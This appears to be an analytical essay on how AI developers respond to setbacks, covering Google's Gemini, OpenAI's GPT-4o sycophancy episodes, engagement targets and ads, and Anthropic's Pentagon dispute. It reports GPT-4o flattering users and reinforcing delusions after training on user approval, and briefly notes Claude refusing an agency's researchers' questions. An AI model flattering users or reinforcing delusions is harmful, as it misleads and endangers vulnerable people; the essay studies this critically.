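Google has fallen behind at least twice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten Search, according to Fortune (2025), so the alarm was about market position from the start. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 and began to release its Gemini models. In November 2025 Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. By then the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google took about three years to catch up. Its models, benchmark scores and share of users improved together, so we can't tell from this episode which of them it wanted most.

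The second episode is more useful. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship, for June 2026 and missed the date. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026) attributes the delay to the model's weak coding performance. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, adds that Google rejected candidates for the model because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its line of small, cheap models. If Google had only wanted to raise its best score, it could have released one of these candidates. But this is weak evidence, because Google's best model ranked tenth on one widely used index in early September, and a slightly better one wouldn't have come close to the top.

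Meanwhile, Google released four Flash models between May and early September. On one coding test, the newest Flash model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of their runs, but Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus 5 cost $11.84. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse". Demand was growing quickly and Google was short of computing power, so a company that mainly wanted customers would have done much the same.

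A company that wanted the most capable model might have done the same, because Flash models take less computing power to modify, which lets several teams try different ideas at once and use what they learn on a larger model. By April Google had also set up a coding team with direct involvement from cofounder Sergey Brin, who saw better coding as a step toward AI that improves itself. Google eventually shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. On September 30, as 9to5Google reported, it announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, and at first it restricted who could use it.

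Argon makes it look premature to conclude that Google had settled for cheap models, although the evidence up to the beginning of September supported that conclusion. Because few people can use Argon, it does little for Google's market share in its first weeks, but Google may expect it to help later.

### OpenAI's code red

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red on December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. ChatGPT had lost ground to Gemini, though it hadn't become worse. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI CEO declares "code red" as Gemini gains 200 million users*, quotes a leaked memo in which Altman wrote, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." He put off work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he intended to delay these projects rather than scrap them.

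He mostly asked for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. These make a chatbot more pleasant to use but do little to raise its scores. A company that wanted only the most capable model would probably have moved people from products to research instead. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that the aim was to make it more capable, "continue growing, and expand access around the world". Of the three readings, market position fits best. Delaying advertising is consistent with this, because OpenAI was temporarily giving up income to keep its users.

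In the memo, OpenAI also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and claimed that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' to Refocus ChatGPT*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. A model that close to launch must have been in development long before the memo, so its release does not show that OpenAI recovered in ten days. OpenAI may have foreseen the competition or simply been keeping to its schedule.

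Here are the records for the three companies, with the entries from the earlier record of the GPT-4o withdrawal.

| Entry | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was disturbed | Llama 4's poor reception, April 2025 | ChatGPT's success, 2022; a late flagship, June 2026 | Gemini 3's success, November 2025 |
| What changed | Leadership, staff, training methods and spending | Merged laboratories; later, a coding team | Staff moved to ChatGPT; other products waited |
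| What came back | A competitive model, then one that Meta calls frontier-level | A benchmark lead in 2025; a new flagship in 2026 | A new model; any effect on ChatGPT's lead is harder to isolate |
| By what route | Scale AI deal, hiring, closed models, then some open ones | The Gemini line; later, a run of Flash models before Argon | Faster work on the existing product |
| How long it took | Two months to the Scale AI deal, 12 to Muse Spark, 18 to Muse Wonder | About three years; then three months past the June target | Two weeks to the memo |
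| Which goals it separates | Score from the other two | Very few in 2022–25; capability from market position, weakly, in 2026 | Market position from the other two, moderately |

### Inflection, which did not come back

Inflection, the startup behind the chatbot Pi, had raised more than $1.5 billion by March 2024. Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft* reports that Pi struggled to keep pace with the models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That month Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, chief scientist and most of its staff, in a deal that *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* puts at $650 million. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reports that the remaining company planned to work with business customers. A year later its new chief executive, Sean White, was still following that plan, and Tech Brew's *Inflection’s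 CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) found him more interested in practical uses than in pursuing superintelligence.

We can't tell what the old Inflection would have done about its next weak model, because the people who had been pursuing the goal of building a leading model left. Mustafa Suleyman, the departing chief executive, went on to run Microsoft's new AI division. Their departure acted as a fink, a change that removes a disposition just when it would be tested, so the company's later behavior doesn't show that it never had that goal. The company that remained found another source of income, as we would expect if it was trying to survive.

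Inflection is useful mainly as a comparison, because it shows that a developer doesn't automatically go back to building frontier models after falling behind. The returns of Meta and Google therefore need an explanation, which is partly money. Meta could use its advertising income to buy a new team for nearly ten times what Inflection had raised in its whole history, while a poorer company with the same ambition might have ended up selling chatbots to businesses. Inflection is also a reason not to choose cases from a list of today's leading developers, since such a list leaves out the companies that didn't recover from their setbacks.

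## What do developers return to when users and critics object to a model?

In August 2025, some of OpenAI's customers pleaded with the company to bring back GPT-4o, while reports were spreading that the same model had contributed to psychotic episodes in other users. Nearly everyone wants a weak model replaced with a better one, but objections to a model's behavior can conflict, so the company has to choose which ones to act on. Those choices may help distinguish between possible goals that would each explain a single withdrawal.

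Paying users can cancel their subscriptions, so a company that aims at revenue can be expected to respond to them quickly, even when their requests are bad for them. Outside critics, such as psychiatrists and researchers, have little direct effect on income, so a response to them is better evidence that the company is pursuing its stated mission. Courts and regulators can order changes or make it expensive to refuse them, and almost any company would comply, so compliance is the least informative about a company's goals. These groups overlap, since a psychiatrist's warning may frighten subscribers once newspapers print it, and a lawsuit may begin with an ordinary customer.

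### Correcting an output or changing the signal

How a developer corrects a model matters as much as whose complaint it answers. A rollback or a new system prompt changes the answers that users see but does not change the reward signals. If the developer trains its next model on the same signals, training will push that model toward the old behavior.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. During training, the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer, and the training process rates each of them by the formula

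reward = q + w × a − v × f

Here *q* is the rating from the main reward signal, *a* is how much users approve of the answer, and *f* is how flattering it is. The developer chooses the weights *w* and *v*. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer | *q* | *a* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With no penalty for flattery (*v* = 0), the candid answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.6. If the developer sets *w* to 1, the flattering answer scores 1.5 and the candid one 1.3, so training makes flattery more likely. A new system prompt may suppress flattery in the current model, but a flattering answer would still score 1.5 in the next round of training.

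The developer could instead cut *w* to 0.5, and the candid answer would win by 1.1 to 1.05. Or it could leave *w* at 1 and set *v* to 0.5, and the candid answer would win by 1.25 to 1.1. With that penalty, the flattering answer would win again if the developer later raised *w*, the weight on users' approval, above 1.3.

If a company corrects flattering answers but keeps rewarding approval as heavily as before, it probably still wants the approval and minds the flattery only when people notice it. If it cuts the weight on approval and keeps it low even as usage suffers, it probably isn't pursuing approval or usage for their own sake. If it adds a penalty for flattery, it is still seeking approval, but within a limit, much as Simon's dieter looks for the most nutritious food that a budget allows.

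A company may leave a signal alone for innocent reasons. It may not know which signal caused the problem, or the signal may be useful for other purposes. Outsiders rarely learn the weights, so they have to rely on what the company and its employees say about them.

### The April 2025 update

For the update that made GPT-4o so flattering, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some ChatGPT users in an *A/B test*, which gives different groups different versions and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

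OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, including some to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented example, this would be a rise in *w*.

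OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI released the update despite its expert testers' doubts.

How much that decision reveals depends on what the testers had said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew what the problem was and gave more weight to the usage figures. If OpenAI's account is right, the company was guessing what its users would like without good information.

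After the release, users complained, and within days OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. But GG was also sycophantic, though less so. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for making the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

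So OpenAI restored a capable model that was still rather flattering. The choice of GG is more informative than the withdrawal of HH, because OpenAI had to give up either some capability or some protection against flattery, and it gave up the protection. This might have been a sensible stopgap in a weekend emergency, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

In March, before any of this happened, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. These users weren't complaining, and most presumably would have opposed a fix. OpenAI took two or three days to act once users found HH annoying, but about five months to replace the default model that had enthralled the people who wrote the emails.

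The comparison is unfair in some respects. A rollback takes a day, whereas making a model safer for people in distress takes new tests and training. OpenAI also didn't know how common the problem was, because its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. But ignorance doesn't explain its choice of GG in April. OpenAI already knew that GG flattered people, and chose it for other reasons over versions that flattered them less.

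### Did OpenAI change what it rewards?

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its second explanation, three days later, was mostly about testing and approval. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new models early, and hold back a launch over a model's personality or honesty even when A/B tests looked good. It didn't promise to stop rewarding thumbs-up ratings, which it said were often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

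These promises would change how OpenAI chooses among finished models, which can be nearly as effective as changing how it trains them. If the company rejected every model that flattered users, its engineers would soon stop producing them. But a check before release is easier to waive than a penalty during training, particularly when the model that fails the check is the one users like best.

OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. In its technical report on GPT-5, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company acknowledged that system prompts affect a model less than post-training does. OpenAI therefore took conversations like those in real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. This is the penalty *v* in the invented example. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming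 to an end*, OpenAI later claimed that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor.

Adding a penalty doesn't show what happened to the reward for approval, which predated the thumbs-up signal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, trace GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to an internal shift toward users' feedback and away from professional evaluators. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the April update to be the first with an added reward based on thumbs-up data. If so, the rollback removed the effect of the thumbs-up ratings but not of the paired comparisons,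 which may be why GG was flattering too.

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these preferences were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests, according to people who spoke to Schechner and colleagues. Users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. A company that wanted only the most capable model would have had little reason to keep using it. This is some of the best evidence that usage, or something that usage brings, was one of OpenAI's goals during this period. But the evidence comes from unnamed employees, and the method could have improved ChatGPT in ways that tests of science and reasoning don't measure, such as how well it explains a tax form.

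In his code-red memo of December 2025, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of these signals and could now enjoy the benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

In the example's terms, OpenAI had added a penalty and was now preparing to raise *w* again. The memo is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI had permanently given up users' approval as a training target after April. But it doesn't show that OpenAI planned to go back to flattery, since "better use" might mean learning more carefully from the same clicks.

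### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* connects the removal with public reports of psychotic episodes among users. But companies normally replace old models with new ones, so the removal alone doesn't show that OpenAI was acting on those reports.

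Users objected at once. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others had built their work around the model. GPT-5 also made a bad first impression because the system that chose which version of it answered each question broke down for part of the launch day. Altman announced on August 8 that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He added, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to offer its older models. Within a week, all paying users had GPT-4o back in their menus by default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

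Altman knew the risk by then. On August 10 he wrote that most users could keep a clear line between reality and fiction but a small percentage couldn't, and that the company didn't want its AI to reinforce delusions in fragile people (quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*). OpenAI was therefore restoring a model because some users wanted it, even though it believed the model was risky for others. This case helps more than the April rollback in telling the company's possible goals apart, because a company guided only by users' welfare would probably have hesitated longer, or looked first for a way to keep the model from the people it might harm.

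Two details favor revenue or usage as the explanation. OpenAI returned the model only to paying users, and Altman made its future depend on how many people used it rather than on the harm it did. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to customers leaving. OpenAI could have limited access to paying users for other reasons, since an extra model costs money to run and the company may have wanted to keep the riskier one away from the general public. It could also have believed that adults should be free to choose.

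OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users, but GPT-5 remained the default for everyone else. Whatever its reasons, the company kept most of the improvement in safety, because far more people use a default model than look for an old one in a menu.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer on August 15, after complaints that it was too formal, by adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company announced that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Futurism noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising people's questions differs from flattering them. Still, the company had no such test in April, and it was now looking for changes that users would like and then checking that they didn't exceed a limit on flattery.

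### Engagement targets and OpenAI's explanation

Three days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denied that the company's goal was to hold people's attention. The post said OpenAI cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. OpenAI did, however, track return visits as a sign of usefulness. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

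In October, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's target of more daily users doesn't contradict its denial that it tries to keep people talking, because someone who asks ChatGPT one question every morning counts the same as someone who talks to it until midnight. But it is unclear whether people who come back are better off. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social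 outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but either way a return visit is an unreliable sign that ChatGPT has helped.

A company that valued returning users only as a sign of usefulness would have to exclude visits from people who had become dependent on its chatbot. OpenAI did start to measure dependence. In a sample of conversations collected after GPT-5's release, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The reported 5% target does not distinguish these users from others.

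The company also worked on safety during the same weeks. On October 3 it updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, as graded by other language models. Treating people in distress better has no obvious benefit for daily user numbers, so if OpenAI aimed only at usage, the work would need another explanation, such as fear of lawsuits.

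In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had barred since around the time of its split with the companion app Replika. If OpenAI treats users' safety as a constraint and usage as the goal that guides its choices, we would expect this order of events. The company falls short of an acceptable level of safety, works to restore it, and goes back to making the product more attractive once it believes it has succeeded.

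By this time OpenAI had pursued usage, or the approval that brings it, by several routes. It had restored GPT-4o, made GPT-5 warmer and offered a choice of personalities, and in December it would turn back to user signals. These changes are only weak evidence of plasticity, because the chance baseline for such decisions is high. People who run a consumer product spend most of their time on changes consumers might like, and a company that mainly wanted to help its users would also have listened when they called the new model cold. The promise to relax restrictions is slightly stronger evidence than the rest, because OpenAI had recently learned what harm an overly agreeable chatbot could do.

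### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o. In a public question session that October, he said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later.

OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and the company had built what those users liked into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with better support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

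OpenAI retired GPT-4o although more than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who believed the model had talked him out of suicide, called the decision evil. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had given way to such users within a day.

The retirement of GPT-4o is not good evidence that OpenAI put users' safety ahead of their approval, because the company had little to lose by then. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and they could choose a friendly tone in a newer one. Usage that low met the condition for retirement that Altman had set in August, and a company interested only in usage might have dropped the model for that reason.

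OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A California judge consolidated the cases about a week after OpenAI announced the retirement, so the ruling can't have prompted it, but the lawsuits might have. They would give a company concerned with survival a reason to withdraw the model even if it didn't care about its users' welfare. But GPT-4o remained available to outside developers through OpenAI's programming interface, as *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. This is odd if the company thought the model too dangerous for anyone to use, and less odd if it was worried about vulnerable people on ChatGPT itself, or about being responsible for them.

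| Event | Who objected | What came back | What stayed changed | The training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update | Some testers before release, then users | The March version, which was also too flattering | OpenAI promised new checks before release | Rollback removed the effect of the added ratings; OpenAI promised more weight for long-term satisfaction |
| August 2025 removal of GPT-4o | Users, including paying ones | GPT-4o for paying users, and some warmth in GPT-5 | GPT-5 remained the default | OpenAI had penalized sycophancy in training GPT-5 |
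| February 2026 retirement of GPT-4o | Doctors and families objected to the model, and attached users to its removal | Friendlier tones in newer models | GPT-4o left ChatGPT | In December, Altman had asked for better use of user signals |

### Has the change lasted?

The penalty for sycophancy would mean little if OpenAI had dropped it when usage was at risk. Outsiders can test the models for this, though they can't see the reward signals. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Digital Trends, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, describes two more studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o,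 and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

GPT-5.2 came out ten days after Altman's memo about user signals, too soon for the memo to have affected it much. Transluce's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, is better evidence that the improvement survived the renewed push for usage. It suggests that the limit on flattery held even if OpenAI again gave users' preferences more weight. This is evidence of persistence because the company had both the means and a commercial reason to let the limit weaken.

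OpenAI's motive for holding to that limit is harder to determine. Lawsuits over GPT-4o continued throughout the period, and with more than 900 million weekly users, the company has reason to fear more of them. Either concern for users or fear of lawsuits would have led OpenAI to penalize sycophancy in August 2025, when the Raine family sued over their teenage son's suicide, and to keep the penalty afterward.

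## What do developers return to when revenue falls or is at risk?

Nobody has documented a sustained fall in revenue at a leading AI developer. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly from its own announcements and from leaks. Inflection changed its business only after Microsoft had hired most of its staff, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of financial pressure.

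The evidence therefore has to come from periods of slower growth and from cases where a company chose to put income at risk. Both are weaker tests than an actual fall in income, because a company with fast-growing income can afford to pursue several goals at once.

### Slower growth at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). That is an increase of 144%. Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

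Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in three months, which would be fast for most companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used a slightly lower estimate and called it "not good growth". He thought Anthropic's models had compared poorly with OpenAI's for a time. If Anthropic's managers also judged the quarter against the previous one, as Cyert and March's theory suggests, they may have started looking for remedies while revenue was still rising.

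New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. We can't tell from this amount why Anthropic charged less. A company that aims at revenue might well cut prices when a rival's models improve, but large customers also often negotiate discounts as they buy more, and a developer may cut the price of a model because it has become cheaper to run.

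Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Much of the third quarter's cost came from decisions that managers made in 2025, because the company arranges most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. The loss therefore doesn't show that the company responded to slower growth by spending more. If managers responded to the slowdown by ordering less capacity, the effect might not appear in the accounts until late 2027 or 2028.

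Anthropic rents expensive short-term computing capacity when its customers or researchers need more than it has. An observer could learn more quickly from this capacity because the company can give it up sooner, and must then decide whether customers or researchers get less.

### Was advertising a new route to an old goal?

In 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) reports that he found combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and argued that ads set users' interests against those of the company serving them. He also liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers weren't influencing its answers.

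Not all of OpenAI's managers shared Altman's reluctance about ads. eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024) reports that by December 2024 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was publicly discussing the possibility of ads. Altman's view later softened. Search Engine Land quotes him saying that he loved the ads on Instagram and that OpenAI could probably make an advertising product that was "a net win to the user".

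On January 16, 2026, a few weeks after the code red in which Altman had put off work on advertising, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Free users and subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month, would see ads, while more expensive plans would stay ad-free. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented the decision as a way to let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. The company promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that ads would not influence those answers.

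Critics saw OpenAI's decision to run ads as a reversal under financial pressure. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the decision to internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On this view, OpenAI turned to ads as a new source of revenue when subscriptions weren't bringing in enough.

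However, a projected loss is different from a fall in income. OpenAI could have reduced the loss by spending less on training, but it looked for more income instead. A company that wanted the most capable model would do the same, because it would need revenue to pay for research. So the projected loss helps explain why OpenAI needed money, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted the money for.

OpenAI's own explanation is plausible, though perhaps incomplete. Free users cost money to serve, and advertising can cover that cost without a subscription. Keeping ads off the expensive plans doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, because those subscribers already pay well and might leave if ads appeared. The chance baseline is also high, since many free consumer services carry advertising regardless of their owners' other goals.

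Avoiding ads does not seem to have been one of OpenAI's goals. If it had been, we would expect the company to have defended that position for longer, or to have gone back to it after the first test. Instead, it expanded the program. In March it reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. In May it announced plans to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Altman's dislike of advertising seems to have been a preference about means, and it was his more than the company's.

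OpenAI also claimed that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, as CMOtech reports. The test results don't show whether this is true, because if ads brought in money and trust held up, OpenAI didn't have to choose between them. OpenAI also chose the measures of trust and published the results itself. A conflict between revenue and trust may become more likely as the program grows. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and ads that look more like the rest of a conversation might earn more but make people trust the answers less.

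We can also separate access from revenue by looking at how OpenAI treats free users in countries where advertisers pay less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a free user costs OpenAI $8 a year to serve, and that advertisers pay $20 a year to reach a user in the United States but only $2 to reach one in a poorer country. OpenAI would make $12 a year on the American and lose $6 on the other user. We would expect it to tighten the limits on free use in the poorer country if it wanted revenue, and to spend some of the $12 on keeping them generous if it wanted to give as many people as possible access to ChatGPT.

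Outsiders could compare the limits in different countries fairly easily, but they would have to do so for several years, because a company that aims at revenue might also accept early losses in a country where it expects incomes to rise.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), a stated principle conflicted directly with near-term revenue. In June 2024, Anthropic became the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to sign contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each.

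In later negotiations, the department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked for two exceptions. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that the company objected to the mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons.

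On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. Anthropic replied that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either use, and that it would go to court.

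Even if the department had paid the full $200 million in one year, the contract would have equaled only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.59 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Hegseth had made a much larger threat, implying that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. That would have affected many large corporations and some of the suppliers Anthropic depends on.

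Anthropic refused while it still faced that threat, which makes the refusal more informative than the size of the contract suggests. But the company believed that Hegseth had no legal power to carry it out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote on March 5 in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation plainly applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He may therefore have expected to lose little more than the department's own business.

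The courts have since split over the designation, which the government made under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one of them was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that the model would fail during an operation, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority also found that the law didn't require Anthropic to have meant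 any harm.

Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October. It was still contesting the decision on November 13, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and government contractors that relied on Claude faced legal risk in the meantime. By May 1, the Pentagon had already agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including Anthropic's rivals Google and xAI, on its classified systems.

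Anthropic has held to its two exceptions through a presidential order, a formal designation and a defeat in court, which is evidence of persistence. The lawsuits are weaker evidence, because they defend Anthropic's sales as well as its limits on use. A company that cared only about revenue might also have sued, but it would have had good reason to offer the department a compromise after losing.

### Principle, reputation or staff?

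A company might refuse a contract now because it expects to earn more later. Harris and Cho report that the government's actions made contractors cautious but also brought a surge in public adoption of Claude. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. It was already growing very fast, so we can't tell how much the dispute contributed, but the dispute didn't ruin the business.

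The surge could explain the refusal only if managers expected it. They could easily have foreseen some public sympathy, but it would have been harder to predict that new customers would outweigh the risk of an open conflict with the government, particularly while they didn't know how far Hegseth would go.

Anthropic's need to keep its staff explains its refusal of the Pentagon's terms at least as well as its leaders' belief in the mission does. Many employees joined because of the company's commitment to safety, and it warned investors that morale could suffer and people could leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. If Anthropic had accepted the terms, it might have lost researchers it could not easily replace. Even a company that wanted only the most capable model would have to take that risk seriously. The mission would then still affect the company's decisions through employees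 who believe in it, whether or not its leaders do.

Anthropic also gave different reasons for the two exceptions. It said that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, but it objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough. If models become much more reliable, the company could drop its objection to the weapons without contradicting itself. Its objection to surveillance doesn't depend on how good the models are, so whether the company keeps that objection will be the better test of whether its goals persist.

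A refusal that got no publicity would show more clearly whether a developer acted on principle or to protect its reputation. Anthropic's treatment of customers who break its rules is closer to such a case. The company estimated that customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for that period was $33.2 billion, so these customers accounted for $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least eight times the full value of the Pentagon contract.

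Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement might reduce its revenue and growth, but didn't estimate the loss. If it removes most of the customers who break its rules and doesn't replace the income, it will have lost far more by enforcing those rules than by its position on surveillance. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic would want to stop those laboratories even if it cared only about staying ahead. We would learn more about its goals from how it treats profitable customers who break the rules without competing with it, such as a company that uses Claude to run scams.

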